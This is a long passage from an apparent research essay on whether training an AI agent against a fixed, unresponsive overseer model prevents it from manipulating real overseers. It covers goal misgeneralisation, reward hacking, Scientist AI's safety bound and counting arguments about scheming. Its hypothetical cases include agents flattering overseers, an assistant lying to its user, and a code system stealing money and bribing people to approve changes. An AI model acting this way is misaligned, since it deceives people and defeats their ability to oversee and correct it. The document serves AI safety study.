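Other results suggest that an unrewarded habit can change during training. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied models rewarded only for correct final answers. They proved that such a reward sets no limit on how far the language of a model's written reasoning can drift from ordinary human language. They also found that separate runs, starting from the same model and using the same data, drifted in different ways. The theorem is compatible with *RL's Razor*, because a model can tend to stay close to its starting point even when the reward permits it to drift. But since separate runs can drift differently, a developer can't assume that two policies trained on the same unresponsive overseer will have the same habits of persuasion.

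A quirk of the training algorithm can also change a policy's habits. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on rewards assigned by a coin toss. Clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change an output's probability, still made the models' outputs more predictable. An unresponsive overseer's approval is likewise unrelated to whether a draft contains a persuasive passage that carries no penalty. If the effect carried over, clipping might make a habit that appears in 20% of drafts rarer and one that appears in 80% more common, regardless of whether either habit was manipulative.

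The argument also applies to good habits. If earlier training gave the base model an aversion to manipulation, so that it persuaded in only one draft in a thousand, training in which persuasion neither raises nor lowers reward would not systematically raise that rate. A developer who wants a policy that is averse to manipulation can try to instil the aversion first, then train with the unresponsive overseer to avoid undermining it.

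### Whether indifference is enough

A defender of this kind of training can reply that the policy does not need to be averse to manipulation. An indifferent policy has no reason to seek influence, so it has no reason to plan for it, practise it or hide it. Indifference also avoids some problems with aversion. An averse agent needs an internal standard for what counts as manipulation, and if the standard is too broad, the agent may withhold a sound argument because it might change the overseer's mind. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that indifference would persist even in an agent much more capable than the people controlling it.

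That last claim applies to an agent that knows how the world works and keeps maximising the altered reward. A deployed policy has only the weights produced by training on that reward, so its indifference may not persist. Where it does persist, two problems remain.

One is influence that nobody intended. In the free case, the policy adds its passage to 20 of every 100 drafts. Each passage raises a real overseer's probability of approval from 0.60 to 0.90, so the overseer approves about six more of every 100 drafts for reasons unrelated to merit. At the 0.2% rate, the policy gains only about one such approval in 2,000 drafts. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) would not count such accidents as manipulation, because its definition is meant to capture influence that the agent's objective systematically encourages. The extra approvals still happen, and whether they do harm depends on how stable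 the overseer's judgement is under influence not aimed at it.

Influence also doesn't require a recognisable trick. On public policy questions, Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasive effect between the model told to use manipulative tactics and the model given only a goal, and both generally moved people more than static information cards did. An averse policy might have a reason to look for signs that it was swaying its overseer improperly and to correct course, but an indifferent one has no such reason. Similarly, the recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation had no reason to slow the drift in its users' tastes.

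The other problem is that incentives can change. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how fragile indifference can be in the related case of a shutdown button. In the simple scheme it examines, an agent that reaches the button receives whatever reward it would otherwise have expected from that point. In one example, the agent lets itself be shut down only because avoiding the button would bring it slightly less reward. The scheme also does not make an agent build the same shutdown property into any subagents it creates. By analogy, a drafting agent that delegates work to another system would have no reason of its own to pass on its restraint.

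In deployment, the drafting agent has a real overseer, and it can gain by persuading them. An indifferent policy that chooses actions by estimating their benefits has reason to persuade once it learns this, whereas one that merely follows habits may carry on as before. Indifference is therefore safest in a policy that is bad at noticing opportunities, which is uncomfortable to rely on as systems improve.

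Further training on real approvals would make the policy persuade more often. If a developer starts from the policy that persuades 0.2% of the time, the optimal policy after this training persuades only about 2% of the time at β = 0.1, but almost 100% of the time at β = 0.01. In this calculation, an aversion to manipulation is also just a low starting probability, so enough reward could overcome it too.

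Some evidence suggests that directly rewarding good conduct makes it harder to undo. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations graded for fifteen traits, including honesty and protecting human agency. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent alignment tests than one trained with the same amount of computation on the usual data. When the researchers trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the model with the trait training held up better on alignment tests.

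This is the closest these experiments come to a trained aversion. However, the researchers say that further work must isolate what caused the improvement, and good scores alone could reflect a policy that behaves well because graders reward it. Penalizing manipulation also requires someone to define which replies are manipulative. Designers turned to indifference partly because they did not trust themselves to do that, so this approach gives up a main attraction of the unresponsive overseer.

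## Goal misgeneralisation: which goal did the fixed model teach?

An agent that is indifferent to manipulation still has a goal, and that goal affects how it treats an overseer who responds. Training on an unresponsive overseer rewards the agent for getting approval. An agent that does well may have learned to write good proposals, or it may have learned to get approval by whatever works, which during training meant writing good proposals.

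*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. The training reward was correct, giving 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else.

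Goal misgeneralisation differs from a loss of competence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost competence, getting stuck and doing nothing coherent. Goal misgeneralisation occurred when they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still moved skilfully around the obstacles, but it followed the partner and collected penalty after penalty.

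Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly chosen reward, where the feedback itself favours the wrong behaviour. For example, chatbots learned to invent successful bookings because their simulated users approved of the invention. An unresponsive overseer is meant to fix that kind of problem, but goal misgeneralisation can remain after the fix.

Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour, so a policy has a goal in a given setting if it performs some task well there. The network need not contain a representation of the goal. A policy can therefore seek approval by whatever means work, even if nothing inside the network represents that aim.

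### Two goals with the same score

In the drafting example, with the same payoffs as before, the two goals lead to the same choice until an overseer responds.

| Goal | With the unresponsive model | Payoff | With a real overseer | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write good proposals | Leaves the passage out | 0.60 | Leaves the passage out | 0.60 |
| Get approval by whatever works | Leaves the passage out | 0.60 | Adds the passage | 0.85 |

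Shah and colleagues imagine a more dramatic version. A company trains a system to write changes to software, and human programmers click "merge" to accept the good ones. The system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", and for a long time the best way to do that is to write useful code. Once the system understands its situation better, it steals money and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story's details implausible, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

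A policy can also manipulate in pursuit of a goal unrelated to approval. In another of their hypothetical cases, an assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's social meetings in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. The drafting agent could similarly have learned the goal of getting good proposals *adopted*, which would give it a reason to persuade an overseer who was about to reject one.

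The failure is harder to notice in the drafting example than in CoinRun. The CoinRun agent scores badly when it misses the coin, so anyone who checks the score can see the failure. The approval-seeking policy gets more approvals in deployment, so a developer who tracks approval rates would see an improvement. Its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation only when measured against what the training score was supposed to represent, which is the judgement of an overseer whom nobody has swayed.

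### The formal version

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem precisely for honesty. They ask whether developers can train an AI system to report what it believes when the people marking its answers know less than it does. In one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label in training is right, the system may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and it will then repeat the engineer's mistakes on code with subtle faults. The paper does not extend its result to manipulation, so applying it here is an inference.

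They use three definitions:

- A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if, in every training condition, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
- A second goal *substantially diverges* from the training goal if there is some condition in which every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the training goal.
- An agent *misgeneralises* if it is optimal for the training goal in the training conditions, but in new conditions it is optimal for a different goal and does very badly on the training goal.

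Their Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal in the training conditions. If the environment is ambiguous between the training goal and a substantially divergent one, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralises.

The proof uses an agent that is optimal for the divergent goal everywhere. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for the training goal in every training condition, so the method may produce it. But the goals diverge, so the agent does very badly on the training goal in at least one new condition.

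Lemma 1 fits the drafting case in two respects. First, Friedl and colleagues allow a change of conditions to give a variable new causes, so the lemma covers replacing an overseer whose mood is unaffected by the draft with one whose mood depends on it. Second, the lemma does not require the assumption, used in several of their other theorems, that the agent's decision affects nothing that in turn affects its score. Manipulation breaks that assumption because it works through the overseer.

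The condition about doing "very badly" is harder to meet. By an unswayed overseer's standards, adding the persuasive passage lowers the payoff only from 0.60 to 0.55. The loss becomes large if persuasion works just as well on a poor draft. Suppose a careless draft saves the agent 0.10 in effort, and an unswayed overseer would approve it with probability 0.10. Its payoff in training is then 0.20, so both goals still favour the careful draft. But if the passage raises the probability of approval to 0.90 whatever the draft's quality, the approval-seeking policy does best by adding the passage to a careless draft, for a payoff of 0.95. By an unswayed overseer's standards, the payoff is 0.15.

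The argument that training on an unresponsive overseer could produce a manipulative policy then has three premises:

1. During training, writing good proposals and getting approval by whatever works call for the same behaviour.
2. The policy stays competent when a real overseer responds.
3. Nothing in the training favours the intended goal over the other.

Even if all three are true, they show only that training *may* produce the manipulative policy. The lemma is equally consistent with an agent that writes good proposals everywhere, and it gives no probability for either outcome.

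### Whether training ties the goals together

Training can separate the goals if the modelled overseer has a fixed blind spot. Suppose it approves almost any proposal that includes a confident budget table. A policy that gives this overseer what it likes will always add the table, so training will favour it over a policy that simply writes good proposals, even though neither policy changes the overseer's mood. Similarly, Friedl and colleagues prove that in question-answering, if an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training gives the evaluator's answer instead of the true one. The goals score equally in training only if the modelled overseer's approval closely tracks merit, which is hard to achieve.

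A developer can also separate the goals on purpose by including training cases in which pursuing the unintended goal scores poorly. This works well in games. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests training methods that choose levels on which the current policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score, so they usually choose more levels where the two goals conflict. In a maze game whose cheese was nearly always in one corner, all of these methods taught agents to seek the cheese when 1% of the available levels put it elsewhere. With the same 1%, ordinary training still taught them to seek the corner.

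But such methods can only select from existing cases, and if the model of the overseer is unresponsive, there are no cases in which persuasion works. Its unresponsiveness removes both the incentive to manipulate and the evidence that would distinguish the two goals.

Farquhar and colleagues' recommender set-up, in which simulated people respond but their responses don't affect the score, would restore that evidence. A policy that seeks the overseer's actual approval would add the passage and win approval, but it would score 0.55 instead of 0.60, so training would favour the other policy.

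A few such cases might not be enough. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept gathering shields long after the monsters had gone. They had sometimes eaten apples in training and had never received a reward for a shield, so their training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and learned the intended behaviour. Work with an overseer can also last much longer than a training episode.

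### Whether competence survives

The CoinRun agents could still run and jump because they had practised both throughout training. A drafting agent gets no such practice at persuasion, since an unresponsive overseer gives no feedback about which appeals work. If the agent can manipulate a real overseer, it must have learned the skill elsewhere, most plausibly from the base model's training text.

The lemma also assumes an unusually well-informed agent. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that takes a description of the current conditions and returns a policy for them, so their agent is in effect given the information that the overseer now responds. A deployed network has to infer this from its inputs, and it may fail to use the relevant information. For example, the agent that followed the misleading partner could observe its own penalties but kept following.

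That last result could be reassuring here, because a failure to adapt can preserve restraint as well as a bad goal. If a policy learned to write plain drafts as a habit, the habit might persist despite clear signs that a real overseer would respond to flattery, just as the habit of following persisted despite the penalties.

### Which goal tends to win

The premise that training favours neither goal is the weakest of the three if we take it as a claim about real training. Friedl and colleagues call a training method "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. (This is a property of the method and is unrelated to a policy's indifference to manipulation.) The method may still favour one agent without the developers knowing which.

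Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse one source of such a lean. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, each with a weight that gives the probability that the model follows it. Training adjusts only the weights. Write wᵢ for the weight of policy i, rᵢ for its average reward, and R for the average reward of the whole mixture. Each weight depends on an adjustable number, its logit, and gradient ascent changes that logit at the rate

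wᵢ × (rᵢ − R).

Policies with less than the top reward gradually disappear. Among policies that share the top reward, the bracketed term is the same, so the one with more weight gains weight faster. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that its lead keeps growing.

Suppose a model starts with a weight of 0.30 on writing good proposals, 0.20 on getting approval by whatever works, and 0.50 on an inferior way of drafting. These equations give weights of about 0.82 and 0.17 for the first two by the time the third has fallen to 0.01. Training on an unresponsive overseer would have turned a modest lead into a large one without rewarding either goal more than the other. If the first two starting weights were swapped, getting approval by whatever works would end up with the large lead instead.

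This calculation leaves out the penalty for moving away from the base model, which would keep the two goals at their original odds. With or without that penalty, the result depends heavily on what the model learned in earlier training.

The most systematic evidence on how earlier goals affect later ones comes from Brown and Young's maze agents, whose first preferences outlasted a second round of training. The researchers trained 108 agents. Twelve learned to reach one kind of object, and the other 96 learned to reach one kind and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. These objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had met in training.

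Nothing in the training determined what an agent should do in these tests, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young scored the objects so that the difference between two scores predicted the agent's choice. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs identified the preferred object in 89.7% of the rest, excluding near-ties. That figure covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, most of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. So a policy's behaviour outside its training can follow consistent preferences that nobody chose.

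Shape generally had more influence than colour, and crosses had the most influence. When the first and second targets shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the shared feature and left the new one weak. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. In this model, training raises the values of the target's features until their total reaches a set level.

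Here is a simplified version with a level of 1 and features that are all equally easy to learn:

| Feature | After training on a red diamond | After further training on a red cross | After training on a red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The red cross already has a value of 0.50 when the second round begins, because it is red. Training only needs to add the remaining 0.50, which it splits between "red" and "cross". The agent ends up valuing diamonds more than crosses, although crosses were its most recent target.

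Brown and Young fitted their full model to the agents' choices and compared it with simpler versions. The full model had an average prediction error of 0.151. A version that used only the last round of training did clearly worse, at 0.204, while one that left out the order of the rounds did almost as well, at 0.153. The agents' choices therefore depended much more on what they had trained on than on the order of training.

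By analogy, suppose a language model's earlier training rewarded accurate, useful writing. Training it on an unresponsive overseer's approval would reward useful writing again, and the model might not learn to pursue approval for its own sake to any great extent. But if earlier training on human ratings had taught the model to please its raters, the new training could strengthen that goal, since it still rewards pleasing the overseer. On this view, a developer should care at least as much about what a model learned before this training as about the training itself.

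The maze results give only limited support to that argument. The agents were small networks that started from random weights. Each sequence of targets had at most two targets and was used in only one training run. The agents' possible goals differed in visible features such as shape and colour, whereas "useful" and "approved" are much harder to separate, and a language model starts with extensive knowledge of both. The experiments show that early goals can persist and that unplanned preferences can be orderly, but we can't use them to predict which goal a particular language model will have.

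There is some evidence from language models, and it is less encouraging. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a counterpart of CoinRun from school mathematics problems. They gave each problem four possible answers and always put the correct one in position A. They then trained models with reinforcement learning and tested them on new problems with the answers shuffled. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the problems right. The same model got about 67% right when trained on shuffled answers.

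Many of these models could still do the mathematics but chose their answers by the wrong rule. A second language model, acting as judge, found that a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote reasoning that supported the correct answer but selected a wrong option on about 66% of all test problems. The share was 19% under a stricter check that looked only at the final number in the reasoning.

Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone does not explain this, because a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell to 31% accuracy. Part of the explanation may be that the two strategies did not earn the same reward. A model that solves two thirds of the problems earns two thirds of the available reward for correct answers, whereas always choosing A earns all of it, so the shortcut earned more reward for any model that made mistakes. If this explanation is right, the experiment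 resembles a modelled overseer with a blind spot more closely than one whose approval tracks merit perfectly.

The wrong rule was also hard to remove. Mishra and colleagues trained the models for another 200 steps with shuffled answers, and the models recovered unevenly. Two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen runs still chose A on about 84% of questions in a small test on other subjects. If a developer discovers after deployment that a policy learned the wrong goal, retraining may correct the policy only in the situations that the retraining covers.

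### What a developer can infer from behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied how much an observer can learn about a policy's goal by watching it closely during training. They assume that an agent chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will score best, and that this model is accurate in the familiar setting. They then ask which of the agent's choices an observer can rule out in a new setting.

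Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the original setting, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure level. Among those patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI then has to treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. The original data don't determine which treatment it will choose, because a hidden trait could affect both a patient's natural blood pressure and their response to treatment, and the drug changes the blood pressure without changing the trait. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the original data but lead to opposite treatments for the new patients.

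They measure this uncertainty using treatment 1's advantage, which is its expected success minus treatment 0's, according to the agent's model, and can range from −1 to 1. An observer must know that this advantage is above zero to be sure that the agent won't choose treatment 0. In this example, the lowest advantage that fits the data is the share of patients who have that blood pressure and do well on treatment 1, plus the share who have it and do badly on treatment 0, minus 1. That is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0.

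The bound gets weaker as the condition becomes rarer in the original data. An agent trained on an unresponsive model never encounters an overseer it has won over, so the two shares would be close to zero and the bound would be close to −1, which is uninformative. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if an agent learns that part of its environment works differently, and neither it nor the observer knows how, the observer can't rule out any choice. This could apply to a policy that learns only that it now works with real people.

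These bounds assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent pursue a proxy. If success on the observed measure implies success on the proxy at least 90% of the time, the bound for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer assumes nothing about how the measure and the proxy are related, it falls to −1.

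These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a restrained policy is likely to start manipulating. They also use only the agent's behaviour and its consequences. Observing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds, as does knowing how the environment's variables affect one another. A developer can also examine the network's internal computation, or consider which goals its training made easy to learn. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that goal misgeneralisation shows both goals are possible, and that predicting which one a policy will learn requires a better understanding of how networks generalise.

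## Is influence-seeking unlikely when nothing rewards it?

Goal misgeneralisation shows that a policy trained on an unresponsive overseer could manipulate real ones. But there is a serious argument that it almost certainly won't. Steering people towards a result they would have refused usually takes many well-aimed steps, and few networks would take all of them by chance. If training never rewards the result, nothing makes training favour those few networks.

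Bengio and colleagues give a detailed version of this argument, with a theorem. Their version is about a *predictor*, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true, not a policy that acts.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The proposed Scientist AI system is built around a network that takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. Developers would train the network on a fixed collection of records that separates measured facts from records of what people have claimed. They would train it to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating a prior (a starting set of probabilities) on those records.

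Predictions can also steer events. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. A predictor would have a similar incentive if developers scored it on what happened after it released its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it must never select a predictor for the effects of its released predictions. The predictor can still answer questions about those effects. Developers may also add records of these effects to the data for a later training run, but they can't use them to choose between versions of the current predictor.

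The predictor also screens outputs for harm, including its own. Suppose it screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm would require it to pass 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors with a given training loss would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

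### Shuffling the future

They define consequence-invariance with a thought experiment about all possible worlds, each with a complete past and future. A *shuffle* pairs each world with another (or with itself) so that the past stays the same and every event keeps its prior probability. The simplest example swaps heads and tails for a fair coin not yet tossed.

Write Q(y | x) for the probability that predictor Q gives to y if x is true, and σ for a shuffle. The predictor is consequence-invariant if

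Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle, so that it answers the original question and the shuffled question identically. The Bayesian posterior passes this test. The training records lie in the past, which a shuffle leaves alone, and the prior is unchanged by definition, so every probability calculated from the two is unchanged as well.

A half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors and fail the test. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the condition on the training process, by requiring that an update from one predictor to another be exactly as likely as the update between their shuffled versions. This rules out rewarding a predictor for its consequences. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but releasing the first makes heads more likely and releasing the second makes tails more likely. An objective that scores the first higher for making heads more likely would score the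 second higher once heads and tails were swapped, so it is not invariant.

In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the published prediction, as long as the prediction is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any prediction in that range is self-fulfilling, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the predictor should publish. A predictor could steer the number to 10 by leaning towards "up" when the number is below 10 and "down" when it is above.

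A mirror shuffle swaps up with down and positive with negative. Under it, an invariant predictor's lean at 5 must be the opposite of its lean at −5. This rules out steering towards 10, which requires leaning up at both points, but allows steering towards 0, which requires leaning down at 5 and up at −5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they do not analyse.

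### The bound

The theorem concerns a harm that the designers specify. A predictor counts as *dangerous* if releasing its answers, even after screening, would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set threshold compared with never answering. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of the harm divided by the probability that it does not occur.)

Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into *loss bands*, groups with nearly the same training loss, and define two quantities:

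- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band when the networks have their random starting weights.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

The theorem is that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The bound holds within each band because the dangerous fraction starts at no more than R_shell and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average across bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

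All the difficulty is therefore in the size of the two quantities. With an invented R_shell of one in a billion, the conclusion depends on C_bad like this:

| C_bad | Upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | One in a billion |
| 1,000 | One in a million |
| 100 million | One in ten |
| 1 billion or more | No useful limit |

A C_bad of 100 million would give a developer little reassurance. It does not make a dangerous predictor likely, though, because the product is only an upper limit.

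Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Some could still become more common if they happened to share a feature that training favours, such as a particular pattern of gradients. The researchers suggest checking whether such features predict danger among networks with equal loss, and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Nobody can yet compute C_bad or R_shell directly.

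Even if influence-seeking is rare among networks with random starting weights, that alone doesn't make it unlikely after training, because training regularly reaches networks that are almost impossible to find by chance. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that the chance of random starting weights behaving like the trained version of Pythia 31M, a small language model, was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. But this figure compares the trained network with all starting networks, most of which predict text very badly, while C_bad compares only networks with similar loss.

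An experiment on small image classifiers comes closer to what C_bad measures. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how many of the possible weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. They then compared networks found by gradient descent, the standard training method, with typical networks that fit the training images equally well. The gradient descent networks did better on new images, but this advantage generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 images to 600.

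With more data, training looked more like a random draw from the networks that fit, which is mild evidence that C_bad is small. But we can learn little from average accuracy about a one-in-a-billion subset of those networks, because training could make that subset a million times more likely without visibly changing the average.

### Hidden goals, hidden knowledge and the limits of the result

One objection is that training might produce an *inner optimiser*, a process inside the network that searches for ways to reach its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that a harmful plan needs the same coordinated pattern of false reassurances whether the network's errors come from an inner optimiser or from poor approximation, and they argue that this pattern is rare in every loss band.

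The chatbot calculation makes this reply look stronger than it is. The calculation treats the errors as independent, but an inner optimiser would coordinate them. If one network in a million contained a mechanism that produced all 10,000 errors, the dangerous fraction would be at least one in a million, however small the product of the separate probabilities. The bound would still hold, but R_shell would depend on how common such mechanisms are.

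Another objection is that a network may represent facts that its answers do not reveal, which is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. In the proposed design, the system writes out the hypotheses behind an answer in ordinary language and gives each one a probability. Training penalises explanations with inconsistent probabilities, so a misleading explanation would usually increase the loss. Bengio and colleagues concede that knowledge the network can't put into words might stay hidden, and they then rely on coordinated errors being rare.

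They also limit the result to hidden goals in the predictor itself, which leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agents that developers build on top of the predictor. The posterior may also fail to reflect a hazard that is barely mentioned in the data. The argument holds only if screening with a perfect predictor would keep total harm acceptable. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee this, since many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable effect.

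LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and lists agents as a subject of current research. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the argument for LawZero's earlier proposal covers only a bare predictor, and that keeping the predictor bare is a matter of governance. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the programme will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

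### From a predictor to a policy

Part of the argument applies to a policy trained on an unresponsive overseer. Real overseers' reactions never affect its reward, so training cannot favour a policy for its skill at swaying them. With the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, two outputs with equal reward keep the relative odds they had in that model, which corresponds to a C_bad of 1. In the mixture calculation by Barzdukas and colleagues, the rarer of two equally rewarded policies becomes even rarer relative to the other. Both calculations suggest that manipulative policies will stay rare if they start out rare and earn no more reward than the rest.

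But a policy earns its reward by causing outcomes. The drafting agent scores well when its proposal leads to approval in the modelled world. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal based on the realised, *predicted* or desired consequences of a system's outputs, and approval by a simulated person is a predicted consequence. They explicitly exclude reinforcement learning that gives a system preferences about future states of the world. They also warn that training the predictor through interaction and feedback on results would bring back the pressure they want to avoid.

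A path-specific objective stops rewarding the policy for gaining approval by influencing the overseer's judgement, but it still rewards the policy for finding other routes to approval. How much general goal-seeking this produces probably depends on the task. Good habits may be enough for an agent that writes one-page proposals, but an agent that has to get a project through months of varied obstacles would do better if it could work out which action leads to the result in each new situation.

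With that ability, coordinated influence requires much less coincidence. A predictor would need thousands of separate errors that happened to fit together, whereas a policy that chooses actions for their results could produce a campaign of persuasion from one general rule, "do what gets the proposal approved", once it learned that persuasion worked. Training has already rewarded most of what that rule requires.

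Bengio and colleagues also specify that developers would not build their predictor from an existing language model, whereas developers usually build policies from one. If every training run starts from the same base model, the theorem is of no use, because it assumes that training reaches only networks that were possible at the start, which would rule out any change. A developer could instead consider the range of base models that different pretraining runs might have produced. But all of them would have learned from text full of advertising, flattery and negotiation, so there is little reason to expect only one in a billion to be disposed to use such methods.

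The training losses also differ in which faults they penalize. Bengio and colleagues require training to give real weight to the questions on which harm depends, and their objective has a single best solution, the Bayesian posterior. A predictor that gives false reassurance therefore has a higher loss, and enough training should remove the error. Training on an unresponsive overseer provides no such correction, because policies that would treat a persuadable overseer in opposite ways can have the same loss, as in Lemma 1 of Friedl and colleagues.

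Bengio and colleagues identify a related weakness in their own argument. Dangerous predictors may not be rare if the errors that matter lie in *flat directions*, which are changes to a network that barely affect its loss. For a policy trained on an unresponsive overseer, changing how it behaves towards people who do respond is largely a flat direction.

Finally, the theorem is meant for harms that need many coordinated errors. An agent that adds one flattering paragraph for a tired manager needs no coordination. Even if the argument for rarity held for large influence campaigns, this everyday kind of manipulation could still be common.

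### Arguing from numbers of possible goals

A well-known argument for the opposite conclusion, from work on AI deception, also compares how many systems of each kind there could be. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers *schemers*, systems that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because performing well now would help it pursue that goal later. A system that performs well for any other reason needs a fairly specific goal, such as the one its developers intended. According to the *strict counting argument*, training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that perform well.

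Carlsmith gives that version less weight than a *hazy counting argument*, because training may favour one class of system over another. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob will eat when there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The ratio matters less if Bob prefers Mexican food. The hazy argument is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. He estimates about a 25% chance of scheming for a goal-directed system, somewhat better than human level, that understands its own situation and is trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

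A similar argument can be made about the drafting agent. The intended goal is only one of many that would lead it to write plain drafts in training. Others include winning approval, getting its proposals adopted and remaining in use.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. They describe a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. The rules that fit those examples but fail on other pairs vastly outnumber the rules that get most other pairs right, yet the network learned to add. Researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training rarely produces them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

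Commenters under the essay defended a more careful form of counting. One argued for counting the settings of a network's weights rather than the rules those settings implement. Simple rules correspond to far more settings than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. Whether it favours the intended goal then depends on whether that goal is simpler than its rivals, which the example of addition doesn't show.

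*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show how much depends on what one counts. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how the chord is chosen.

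In the discussion below the post, its author gives a biological example. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Evolution produces legs anyway, because they are useful.

This criticism applies to optimistic counts as well as pessimistic ones. Bengio and colleagues avoid part of it by defining R_shell by the actual distribution of starting weights and giving the effect of training its own term, C_bad. But they expect R_shell to be small because they assume that networks are spread roughly evenly within each loss band, which is an assumption about what to count.

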